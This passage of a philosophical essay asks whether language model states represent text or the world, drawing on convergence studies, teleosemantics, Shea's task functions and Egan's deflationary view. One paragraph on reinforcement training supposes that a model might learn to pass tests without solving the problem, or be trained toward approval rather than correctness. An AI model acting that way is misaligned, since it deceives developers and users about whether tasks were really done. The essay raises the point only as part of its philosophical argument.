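Later tests gave mixed results. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins and found that their representations became more alike as their performance improved. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher alignment scores by chance. They shuffled captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. With this correction, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, a common measure that compares the similarities between all the items at once. It stayed near 0.85 on a measure of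 how many near neighbours items share across models. They concluded that models' representations are increasingly alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that vision models and language models agree less about an item's nearest neighbours when the collection is larger. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, because nothing closer is available. When the researchers searched 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might place a picture of a car near pictures of other cars in the same pose, while a language model places its caption near captions about the same model of car. Agreement fell much less between two vision models or between two language models. The researchers also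 found that, among recent language models, better results on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with closer alignment to vision models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models agree about more than close neighbours. It compared the shortest networks of links that join all the items, and found that better models shared more of these links. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its single nearest neighbour, so this measure largely repeats the original nearest-neighbour measure. It also argues that the drop in agreement in larger collections occurs at least partly because the test is stricter, since ten neighbours out of millions are much closer than ten out of 1,024, and that the correction Gröger and colleagues used may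 hide real agreement about the overall arrangement. The evidence that models share broad categories is fairly good, but whether they also share finer or overall structure remains open.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. A natural latent has to meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once we know the latent, learning about one part of a system gives no further information about the other parts. For a latent Λ and parts X₁ to Xₙ, this means that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ). Redundancy means that each part by itself is nearly enough to work out the latent.

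Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If we divide the gas into well-separated chunks, we can work out the temperature from any one of them (redundancy), and once we know it, we learn nothing about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in another (mediation). Whether the gas is above 20 °C does not satisfy mediation, because even if we already know that it is, we can infer from one chunk being at 25 °C that the others are too. The temperature together with the position of a particular molecule does not satisfy redundancy, because most chunks give no information about that molecule's position.

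The main result of *Natural Latents* concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations and whose latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, only if hers is a natural latent. If her latent is the temperature, for example, Bob's must include it, because every chunk carries information about the temperature and his latent has to account for everything the chunks share.

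This gives a precise sense in which the structure of a system can favour some variables over others, including some, like temperature, that are not part of fundamental physics. But the result depends on what the agents can observe. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant points out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. One example is the chemical composition of water, which no one could determine in 1750. Oscar and Twin Oscar could make the same observations and have the same natural latents, yet use "water" to refer to different liquids.

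### From convergence to content

A vision model and a language model may arrange dogs, cars and bridges in the same way because both reflect the structure of the world, or because they have similar architectures, training objectives and data from the internet. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that the untrained ones were more alike, with a CKA score of 0.864 against 0.612. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a model's architectural family predicted alignment better than its data source or the organisation that trained it. Topically related concepts clustered reliably in three of the four models, but synonyms did so in only one. This pattern seems to reflect which words people use together more than the nature of the things those words describe.

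But architecture can't be the whole explanation. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. It also treats the problem of separating shared data from shared world structure as unsolved. How people caption photographs can't explain why the models of molecules and proteins agree, but even those models may agree mainly on whatever is easiest to learn. *Representation biases* (2025) raises this possibility about convergence in general, noting that the easiest features can dominate a system's representations whether or not they matter most to its computations.

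Even if we could rule out all these explanations and show that the structure of the world causes models to converge, it wouldn't follow that this structure fixes what their states represent. Hammers from different countries have similar handles because human hands are similar, but the handles don't represent hands. Landau and Keren make a related objection to Huh and colleagues, arguing that alignment shows only that models organise information in similar ways. The idealised proof has the same limitation. Huh and colleagues say that its "events" need not have any physical meaning, so the proof shows that the networks learn the same statistics, but not what those statistics are about.

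Models can also have the same geometry but different contents. The two language models trained on the matching books of Earth and Twin Earth would get a perfect alignment score, but if they have wide contents, their states for "water" may represent different liquids. Conversely, a vision model that groups cars by pose and a language model that groups them by make may both represent cars, despite their different geometries.

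Green and grue raise the same problem for the argument from convergence. Every photograph that networks have trained on so far dates from before 2030, so every green thing in those photographs is also grue, and the networks' agreement about green things is equally agreement about grue things. If we say that they represent green because green is more natural, we are using Lewis's view to interpret the convergence, so the convergence can't be our evidence for that view.

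## The view that training history fixes content

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on function. These theories start from how a system came to work as it does, which comparisons of finished networks leave out. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive. A heart that has stopped beating still has this function.

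Philosophers can use the possibility of malfunction to explain mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. A theory on which her state represents whatever causes it faces the disjunction problem in this case. But if the state's function concerns only cats, she has misrepresented the paper. The function doesn't require a designer, only a history in which some of the state's effects helped to preserve it.

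### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in its pond is usually a fly. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual state represents a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving.

Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first teleosemantic theories in 1984, looks at the "consumer" of a state, which is whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Millikan asks what had to be true of the world for using the state to help the frog's ancestors survive. Snapping fed a frog only when there was food where it snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food.

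Karen Neander looks instead at what the state responds to. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise her account of toads, which hunt in much the same way. Evolution favoured toads with a state that small, dark, moving things reliably set off, because those toads caught more flies. On Neander's view, the state therefore represents small, dark, moving things. If a biologist rolls a black pellet past the toad, Millikan would say the toad has made a mistake, while Neander would say it has correctly detected something small, dark and moving.

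The philosopher Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's theory with an example about imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things set off, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look for something red. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf and not the colour red. Yet a kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf, and replies that a state can represent properties other than the ones that cause it, since a tortoise can presumably recognise food even though being nutritious is invisible.

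Neander's view fits the science of vision better, because scientists usually hold that a visual system represents visible features before it represents anything invisible. Millikan's view is more useful for explaining why acting on the state worked. For the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, we could ask, following Neander, which inputs activate it or, following Millikan, what has to be true when it is active for the later layers to make a good prediction.

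### Shea's conditions for learning systems

Neural networks don't have ancestors in the biological sense, so a theory that relies only on evolution would give their states no content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a theory that also counts learning. It begins with what he calls task functions. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if it meets two conditions:

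1. S produces F robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances.
2. Either someone intentionally designed S to produce F, or producing F has been systematically stabilised in at least one of three ways:
   - it contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F
   - it contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F
   - S is an organism, and it contributed directly to S's survival

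Egan explains that an internal state must meet two more conditions to be a representation. It must stand in an exploitable relation, either a correlation or a structural correspondence, to features of the environment that matter for the task. The system must also process the state by an algorithm crucial to performing the task.

Shea illustrates the theory with a device that moves along a line. One register, r, correlates with the device's location, and another, t, stores a fixed number. The device calculates δ = t − r and uses it to set the speed of its wheels. If t is 10 and the device is at 4, δ is 6 and the device moves forward. At 10, δ is 0 and it stops. Suppose t originally changed at random until the device reached a power source at 10, and recharging then fixed t at that value. Reaching the power source has become a task function through learning. If noise later makes r read three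 units too high, the device will stop at 7, and we can explain this failure by saying r misrepresented its location.

Many things may correlate with success, so Shea adds that the content must figure in an "unmediated" explanation of it. Suppose a lamp hangs over the power source. Reaching the lamp correlated with recharging, but the lamp did not recharge the device. We could mention the lamp in explaining how the device came to go there only if we added that the lamp makes a power source likely. Shea says in a reply to reviewers that such a condition does not count, and that the content must be the condition that itself helped to cause the stabilisation.

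Shea accepts that design can give a system a task function, but he sets design aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content. If a company intends its chatbot to give true answers, and the chatbot does so robustly, then giving true answers may be one of its task functions. But the content of the chatbot's representations would then derive partly from its builders' thoughts. Training is more relevant here because it might supply a function without relying on anyone's intentions about particular states.

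### What next-token training selects

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in existing text. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_N, the model's loss is:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × [log p_θ(x₁) + log p_θ(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p_θ(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and each p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds about 0.69 to the sum in the brackets once we include the minus sign. If the model gave it 0.01, it adds about 4.61. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small positive number and ∇L(θ) measures how the loss would change if we changed each parameter slightly. The parameters therefore move in a direction that would make the actual text more probable.

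Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to give the network's states functions. Parameter configurations that reduce errors tend to last, as do traits that help organisms reproduce. They note that mutations are random while gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction of lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because natural selection and training both supply a standard for doing well or badly.

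Another difference is that natural selection favours some organisms over others, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. This would be a problem for a theory that required competition between variants, but Shea's condition on learning doesn't require it, as long as past performance helped to shape the present disposition. He does say that people can acquire a habit by imitation without feedback, in which case feedback has not stabilised the habit. Next-token training looks like imitation, but it also corrects the model's errors. Shea allows learning from near misses and from bad results, so a model can acquire the function of predicting a token correctly without having done so before.

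It is harder to say which parts of the network have functions. Gradient descent lowers the loss of the whole network, so a unit can respond to the wrong things without raising the loss if a later unit cancels the effect. Suppose one unit in an image classifier responds to horses and to cows at night, and a later unit reliably cancels its response to cows. The first unit isn't malfunctioning when it responds to a cow. To find its function, we have to look at how later layers use it, as Millikan's theory suggests.

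Training shapes a model's parameters, but most claims about content concern activations, which occur when the model runs. A prompt may describe a woman who appears nowhere in the training data, and the model may keep track of her for several pages without any change to its parameters. Shea discusses a similar case in human infants. If evolution gave babies a mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces, a state that tracks a new person can get its function from the mechanism's. Similarly, if training shaped a general mechanism for keeping track of characters, the state that tracks this woman could have a function even though it has no history of its own.

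### Tokens, text about the world, or the world

The formula for the loss has terms for tokens and probabilities but not for bridges. Suppose the bridge direction becomes active after the words "San Francisco's famous Golden" and makes "Gate" more probable. During training, this lowered the loss because "Gate" was the next token. That token was likely because the passage was about a bridge, and people wrote such passages because there is a bridge in San Francisco. If only the condition that itself causes the stabilisation counts, the passage and the bridge seem to be in the same position as the lamp.

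In animals, the same test usually implies that representations are about the world rather than sensory input. A frog's representation is about the fly, for example, because the frog is fed by the fly and not by the light reflected from it. In a model that has only learned to predict text, success and failure depend on the text, so the test implies that the model's representations are about text.

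Goldstein and Levinstein reply, as Williams does about geography, that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Probes of its activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations that stood for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained only on games that began with three of them did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

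This is good evidence that a model trained only on prediction can learn to track more than which tokens tend to follow which. It is weaker evidence about the world outside the text, because the rules and the list of moves completely determine the position on an Othello board. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules are rather like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. No list of sentences about San Francisco completely determines what is there. Yetman, who also argues that language models have representations, takes no position on whether those representations are about text or the wider world.

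A third possibility is that the content concerns what a text says about the world. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge collapses in the third chapter of a novel. A model will predict the fourth chapter better if its states record that the bridge is gone, even though the real bridge is still standing. If those states had the function of matching the real bridge, they would be misrepresenting it while helping the model predict the text. It makes more sense to say that they represent how things are according to the novel. This also fits factual writing, where what the text says is usually true.

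But even this third possibility involves the bridge. To represent that the bridge has collapsed according to a novel, a state has to be connected with the bridge or with the words that refer to it. The obvious connection is through the people who wrote the training text. So the function of predicting text explains why the model has such a state, but doesn't fully explain what the state is about.

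Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, put more weight on this kind of connection. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives a bank customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores were close to those human assessors had given. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea, modeled on Saul Kripke's version of the causal theory of reference, that the system's causal history gives its outputs contents about credit risk. They use functions mainly to explain what makes the system count as applying "high risk" to a particular person.

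SmartCredit's score of 550 for Lucie can represent different things, depending on whether function or causal history fixes its content. If SmartCredit's function is to match the assessors, 550 represents the score that an assessor would have given Lucie. If the score inherits its content from the assessors' scores, 550 represents how risky it is to lend to her. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her neighbourhood, a low score that repeats their prejudice is correct on the first reading but a mistake on the second, and Lucie would surely want to call it a mistake.

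Goldstein and Levinstein are mostly concerned with whether a network's internal states represent the world at all, and they treat a history of selection as one of several conditions this might require. They can accept that causal history helps settle what the states represent. So the two accounts are compatible, but training alone is not enough to make a state's content about the world rather than about text.

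### Training on outcomes outside the text

Developers also train language models by reinforcement. In a simple version, a model receives a task x and produces an output y, such as a computer program, and the training process increases the average reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and R(y) might be 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The result of running the program on a computer determines the reward, and no existing text supplies the correct answer.

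This fits Shea's condition on learning more directly than next-token training does. The model now writes working programs partly because it did so before and received a reward. Suppose one of its states tracks whether a particular file exists, and the model creates the file when it is missing. To explain why this worked, we have to mention the file itself, not just the fact that people often write about files. The state can therefore represent the file for much the same reason that a register in Shea's device represents a location.

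The same reasoning applies to SmartCredit. If the programmers retrained it on whether borrowers repaid their loans, matching the assessors would no longer count as success. A prejudiced score would be a mistake even if every assessor agreed with it, and we could explain why without referring to the assessors' thoughts.

The rewarded outcome may not be the one the developers wanted. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever acquires a task function through learning, although it does nothing for the rat's survival. Similarly, a model may learn to write programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. If training rewarded those programs, passing the tests is the outcome it stabilised, and states that track the tests may be working as they should. When the reward comes from human ratings, the stabilised outcome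 may be approval rather than correctness.

A model can also keep states from its earlier training. If reinforcement on programming tasks does not change the bridge direction, the direction may still have only the function it acquired from predicting text. Shea allows different sources of function to diverge in this way. Whether a model's states are about text or the world may therefore vary from state to state.

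### Flies, magnets and a cow at night

It's not obvious that selection can distinguish between properties that always occurred together, as it must to fix content. For the frog, food and small, dark, moving things nearly always occurred together. Critics of Millikan add that snapping at a fly helped only if the fly was not infected and no crow was waiting nearby, but we don't want to say that the frog represents uninfected food in the absence of crows. Millikan can exclude permanent background conditions, such as gravity and oxygen, because she counts only conditions that vary with the frog's state. But whether a fly is infected can also vary, so this reply doesn't obviously exclude every unwanted condition.

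Another question is how far away the represented thing is. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud where they can live. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria up to their deaths, the internal magnets may have misrepresented where the safe mud is, or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured following the field because it led to the mud, so the history seems to support both descriptions.

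Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer signs could be what it represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the creature dies, so the list is finite. Peter Schulte extends Neander's theory by making perceptual constancies central, according to a summary on PhilArchive. The bridge direction has something like a constancy, because both written descriptions and photographs of the bridge activate it. This makes it unlikely that the direction represents one particular string of tokens, but it doesn't settle whether the direction represents the bridge or the topic of the bridge.

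An image classifier might have a unit that responds strongly to horses. Shown an image of a cow at night, the unit also responds, and the classifier answers "horse". If the training data included cows at night labeled "cow", this response would have raised the loss, and gradient descent would have tended to weaken it. We can then say that the unit is for detecting horses and that training did not fully succeed.

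If the training data didn't include any cows at night, no such correction took place. A unit for horses and a unit for "horses or cows at night" would have done equally well on every picture. The training history still favours "horses", because there was a horse in the picture whenever the unit helped the classifier give the right answer. Cows at night never contributed to the unit's success, so we don't need to mention them to explain why training kept it. This gives teleosemantics an advantage over theories based only on correlations.

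This reply rules out contents with additions that don't help explain the unit's success, but it doesn't rule out every rival. "Horse-shaped animal" and "thing that people label 'horse'" could both plausibly explain that success. If the people who labelled the pictures had regularly called donkeys horses, responding to donkeys would have lowered the loss too. We can test the two contents on a photograph of a donkey labelled "horse". If we call the label a mistake, we are using a standard from outside the training process, such as what the labellers meant by the word.

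Shea also considers using future feedback instead of past training to fix content, so that the response to the cow would be a mistake if later feedback would remove it. He argues that this makes functions too easy to acquire, because almost any response could turn out to be useful in some circumstances. It also fails to explain why the unit exists now. And if the developers stopped training the network tomorrow, that should not change whether it was wrong about the cow tonight.

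### A trained network that nobody trained

Donald Davidson's Swampman case threatens any theory that bases content on history. As Landau and Keren describe it, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman would behave just like the original, but evolution did not shape him and he has never learned anything. On a strictly historical theory, none of his states would represent his supposed friends, even when he talked fluently about them.

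The equivalent for a network is a file that a random number generator happens to fill with exactly the parameters of a trained language model. This is possible in principle, though with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, it is only as likely as correctly guessing 16 billion coin tosses. The chance network would answer every prompt as the trained one does, and probes and interventions would give the same results on both. But if training history fixes content, none of the chance network's states would represent anything.

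An ordinary copy of a trained model, by contrast, has its parameters because somebody copied them from a trained network, so its history leads back to the training. This matters in practice because almost everyone who uses a language model uses a copy.

Shea accepts that a swamp creature has no contents at first, and tries to make this less surprising. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just produced. One reaches for grapes and gets them, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea argues that nothing yet makes the second monkey's behaviour a failure, even though we want to call it a mistake. Once the monkeys have spent some time eating or learning, one of them has a disposition that its past results help explain. From then on, there are successes and failures for contents to explain. On standard versions of teleosemantics, by contrast, a creature with no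 evolutionary history would never acquire contents, however much it learned.

Shea's answer works less well for the chance network. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so the network would not learn from its successes. It is also not an organism, so it can't acquire a function by keeping itself alive. It could acquire one if people kept and copied it because its answers were useful, since Shea's condition about evolutionary success covers cultural transmission. But if the network stayed on one computer and answered questions for a year, it would probably still not represent anything.

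Many people will find that hard to believe. The chance network would start a new line at the right point for the same reasons as the trained network, and a researcher could explain this by saying that it counts characters. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the researcher is really predicting the network's behaviour from its internal organisation, which doesn't require content. She can also point out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that such theories try to discover the nature of representation, and that recognising something in everyday life doesn't make us experts on its nature.

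Both replies are reasonable, but the first has a drawback. If a description of the network's organisation explains everything the chance network does, it also explains everything the trained network does. History adds an explanation of why the trained network has that organisation and a standard for calling some of its outputs mistakes, but someone who only wants to know how a network produces its answers needs neither.

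### Interpretable features in random networks

Random networks are easy to make if they don't have to work. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared them with trained networks. They made random versions of language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions used the models' parameter values from before training, and others replaced the trained values with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained and random versions.

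To score the results, a separate language model wrote a short explanation of what each autoencoder unit responds to, then used it to predict which tokens in new passages activated the unit. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

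The control suggests that the interpretable units come from structure already in the input. In a random network with fixed parameters, a rare word such as "serendipitous" always enters as the same list of numbers. The random layers scramble that list consistently, so an autoencoder can still find a unit that responds to the word. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers increase this kind of structure, and they leave the cause open.

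Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. A unit that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and a unit that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if units there respond to more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower, and the units did not become more complex with depth. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

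This result shows that we can't infer that training selected a unit for some purpose just because the unit has a clear explanation. It doesn't show that the random networks represent words. Their predictions are very poor, so their states have no success to explain, and on a teleosemantic view those states have no content. Nor does it show that the features of trained networks are illusions, since a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures is quite unlike one that responds to a single token.

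But autoencoders are also trained, to reconstruct activations, so some of what an autoencoder finds may reflect its own training rather than the network's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting values. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 units and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the units as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A theory based on training history therefore needs evidence about which states contributed to the model's success, not just good labels.

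### Does explaining success require the metaphysics of the domain?

Teleosemantics allows the dependence claim, because it lets two systems that are the same inside have different contents. How far this applies to a language model depends on what its states are about. The two models trained on the matching books of Earth and Twin Earth succeeded by predicting the same tokens, so if their states represent only text, they have the same contents. But suppose developers then trained each model to control heating equipment, and rewarded it for boiling what people on its planet call "water". We would explain the Earth model's success by mentioning H₂O and the Twin Earth model's by mentioning XYZ. The models could still be identical inside while their states represented different liquids.

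The explanation claim needs more than this. Roughly, Shea holds that a state represents a condition if its exploitable relation to that condition figures in an unmediated explanation of the system's success. This theory applies to flies, files and locations alike, without an account of what any of them is. It even handles numbers fairly well, which were a problem for simple causal theories because numbers cause nothing. The fact that a line contains 42 characters can still explain why a model was right to start a new line. Peacocke's case depended on the idea that different domains need different relations, but Shea's single theory covers many of those domains. It may not cover thoughts about numbers themselves, or about abstract objects that make no difference to anyone's success.

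As with structural matches, a teleosemantic theory needs to distinguish properties that explain success from properties that merely accompany it. Training history can't supply this distinction. Developers who reward a robot for leaving green tomatoes on the plant, for example, have also rewarded it for leaving grue ones, because every green tomato in its training so far has also been grue. The theory has to take the distinction from an account of explanation, or from something like Lewis's natural properties.

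This partly supports Peacocke, because a theory of content that relies on explanatory properties relies on some general metaphysics. But he also claims that the theory must involve what makes the things in each domain the things they are, and this holds in only some of the examples. To be food for a frog is to nourish it, and nourishment explains the frog's survival, so that explanation includes what makes the property the one it is. By contrast, ancestry may be what makes an animal a horse, but the classifier succeeded because horses have a recognisable shape and people label them consistently, so we can explain its success without deciding what a horse fundamentally is.

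Peacocke could answer that we do have to decide when we ask whether the unit represents horses or only horse-shaped things, because a lifelike statue is horse-shaped but isn't a horse. Whether the unit is wrong about the statue does depend on what horses are. But to choose between the two contents, we would look at whether the training pictures included statues and how people had labelled them. The nature of horses determines which things the chosen content applies to, and this supports dependence more than explanation.

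All this gives little support to the knowledge claim. A biologist can work out that a frog's state concerns food without knowing how digestion works. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether SmartCredit's scores represent risk or assessors' opinions would learn more from the programmers' training records than from a theory of what credit risk is.

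## The view that content is only a gloss on the computation

A description of how the chance network computes would explain all its answers, even though nobody trained it. Frances Egan thinks explanations in cognitive science generally work this way, by describing a computation and the surroundings in which it runs. She calls talk about what the internal states represent a "gloss", an informal description that helps people see what the theory explains. Egan has developed this view since the early 1990s, in papers such as *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* and her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

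### What the theory contains

Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage of the visual system computes ∇²(G ∗ I). Here I is the brightness at each point of the image, G is a bell-shaped function that blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and ∇² measures how sharply the result changes from point to point. Sharp changes often occur at the edges of objects, so scientists say that later structures built from this output represent edges.

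In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan lists what a complete theory of this kind would contain. It would specify the mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it, the structures the algorithm works on, and how neurons realise them. It would also have an "ecological component", which describes the animal's normal environment, including which internal structures reliably correlate with which things outside. Together, these facts explain why computing the function enables the animal to see, and they do not include the fact that a structure represents an edge.

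Egan doesn't think talk of edges is false, and in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) she describes several uses for it. It makes a difficult theory easier to follow, and it lets scientists refer to a structure before they can describe it formally. Above all, it connects the theory with the question that prompted it. People wanted to know how we see depth when the image on the retina is flat, and a page of equations doesn't look like an answer until someone points out which quantity corresponds to depth. The gloss also lets us classify the system's runs as accurate or mistaken.

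Because the gloss serves the theorist's purposes, a theorist can assign different contents for different purposes. Egan suggests that a theorist might choose "fly" to study the frog's place in its environment, "food" to study its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to study its prey-catching mechanism. On this view, Millikan and Neander are not giving rival answers to one question.

Egan adapts a thought experiment from Martin Davies to argue that content matters little to the computation. Suppose a part of one creature's visual system, the "visex", calculates depth from the differences between the two eyes' images, and a physically identical part of another creature's auditory system, the "audex", calculates a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two parts, both creatures would carry on exactly as before. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational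 mechanism with different contents. She thinks real brains may contain such mechanisms too, since each of the senses probably has a device that smooths curves as Marr's filter does.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that this begs the question. The same kind of barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and the two sides disagree about whether we should count the states of two such instruments as the same kind of state. Egan's reason for counting them as the same is that classifying mechanisms without regard to their surroundings produces more general theories. Someone who understands the barometer's mechanism can predict what it will do in an aeroplane, a garage or a place where nobody has yet used one.

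If Egan is right, the explanation claim has very little to apply to. We can't ask which metaphysics of edges makes a state represent edges if only correlations and the theorist's purposes make it do so. The dependence claim survives, because she allows that the right gloss for Oscar's states may mention H₂O and the right gloss for his twin's may mention XYZ. The theory's ecological component still mentions edges and depths, but it only has to include their correlations with internal structures, not an account of what makes a depth a depth.

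A commenter on Egan's summary objected that theorists choose which correlations to include by asking what the system is for, so the theory depends on an interpretation from the start. Egan replied that scientists do begin with a capacity described in terms of content, but their explanation need not mention content. This is a good reply, because an explanation can drop the terms of the original question. People ask why the sun rises, for example, and the answer is that the earth turns. But Egan also said that pragmatic considerations partly determine which correlations are relevant, so the theorist's interests affect the theory as well as the gloss.

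### The exchange with Peacocke

In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (1994), Peacocke objected to theories like Egan's. Psychologists want to explain why a person sees a wall as two metres away. Peacocke argued that if computations involve only states described without content, a computational explanation can tell us how one such state leads to another, but not why the person sees the wall as two metres away. He proposed that some computations are "content-involving", meaning that they compute the content of one state from the contents of earlier ones.

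Egan answered that if we add facts about the environment to the formal theory, we can see why a state in this environment counts as seeing the wall at two metres. Peacocke had already considered this reply. He accepted that such additions might explain how the person interacts with the wall, but said we wanted an explanation of why she is in a state whose identity depends partly on its relation to the wall.

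In response, Egan denied that science has to preserve our everyday categories of mental states. Chemistry doesn't have to keep the categories of folk chemistry. She also found it odd to insist that only states with content can explain states with content, because we could then never explain content in terms of anything more basic. This is a strong objection to the general principle, but Peacocke didn't need the principle to hold at every level of explanation. A biologist can explain a fever by an infection without denying that chemistry explains the infection.

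Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, replied that purely formal explanations leave certain questions about how someone did something unanswered, don't support claims about what would have happened if the contents had been different, and lack the generality of psychological explanations. He added that content-involving explanations are compatible with naturalism.

Suppose a woman walks around a wall. We might say that she saw how close it was, and that she would have turned later if she had seen it as further away. Egan can accept most of this. Egan's ecological component relates the wall's distance to the woman's internal states, and the algorithm relates those states to her steps. Together they imply that she would have turned later if the wall had been further away.

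Generality is harder for Egan to preserve. A bat that uses echoes may turn for the same reason as the woman, because it has registered that a wall is close. The two brains might run quite different algorithms, but Peacocke's explanation covers both because it cites the wall's distance. Egan's formal explanation instead covers one algorithm in many environments, including those where the algorithm has nothing to do with walls. Peacocke's explanation is more useful for predicting what animals will do near walls, and Egan's is more useful for predicting what will happen if someone transplants the visex.

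Peacocke also applied his points to Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write marks on a tape. Suppose a machine's rules turn any row of strokes into a row twice as long. If n strokes stand for the number n, the machine doubles numbers. But some textbooks write n as n + 1 strokes, so that zero is written as one stroke. Under that notation, the machine turns n + 1 strokes into 2n + 2 strokes, which stand for 2n + 1. The rules alone don't determine which function the machine computes.

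Egan says that a device computes the same mathematical function in any environment. In a footnote to her 1999 paper, she grants that naming the function is already a semantic description, though not the sort people usually have in mind. In later work, beginning with *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguishes "mathematical content", such as numbers and vectors, from "cognitive content", such as edges and flies. Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content is really content, since it seems to be only a mapping between a system's states and a piece of mathematics.

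Egan seems to accept something close to this view. She compares mathematical content to measurement. We use numbers to describe temperatures, but a cup of tea doesn't stand in any interesting relation to the number 60. She likewise sees little point in asking whether neurons really represent particular vectors, provided that the mapping captures how their states cause one another. She excludes mappings that are too easy, such as pairing the states of a wall with sums, because we would have to do the adding ourselves. On this approach, "doubles" and "doubles and adds one" are two ways of describing one pattern of causes, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of describing one temperature.

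Some cases don't look like a change of scale. *Content, computation and externalism*, a later paper with the same title as Peacocke's, argues that a system can have several formal structures at once, and that content helps to settle which of them is its computation. For example, a component might use low, middle and high voltages, and its output might be high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It computes "and" if we count only high as 1, but it also computes "or" if we count both middle and high as 1.

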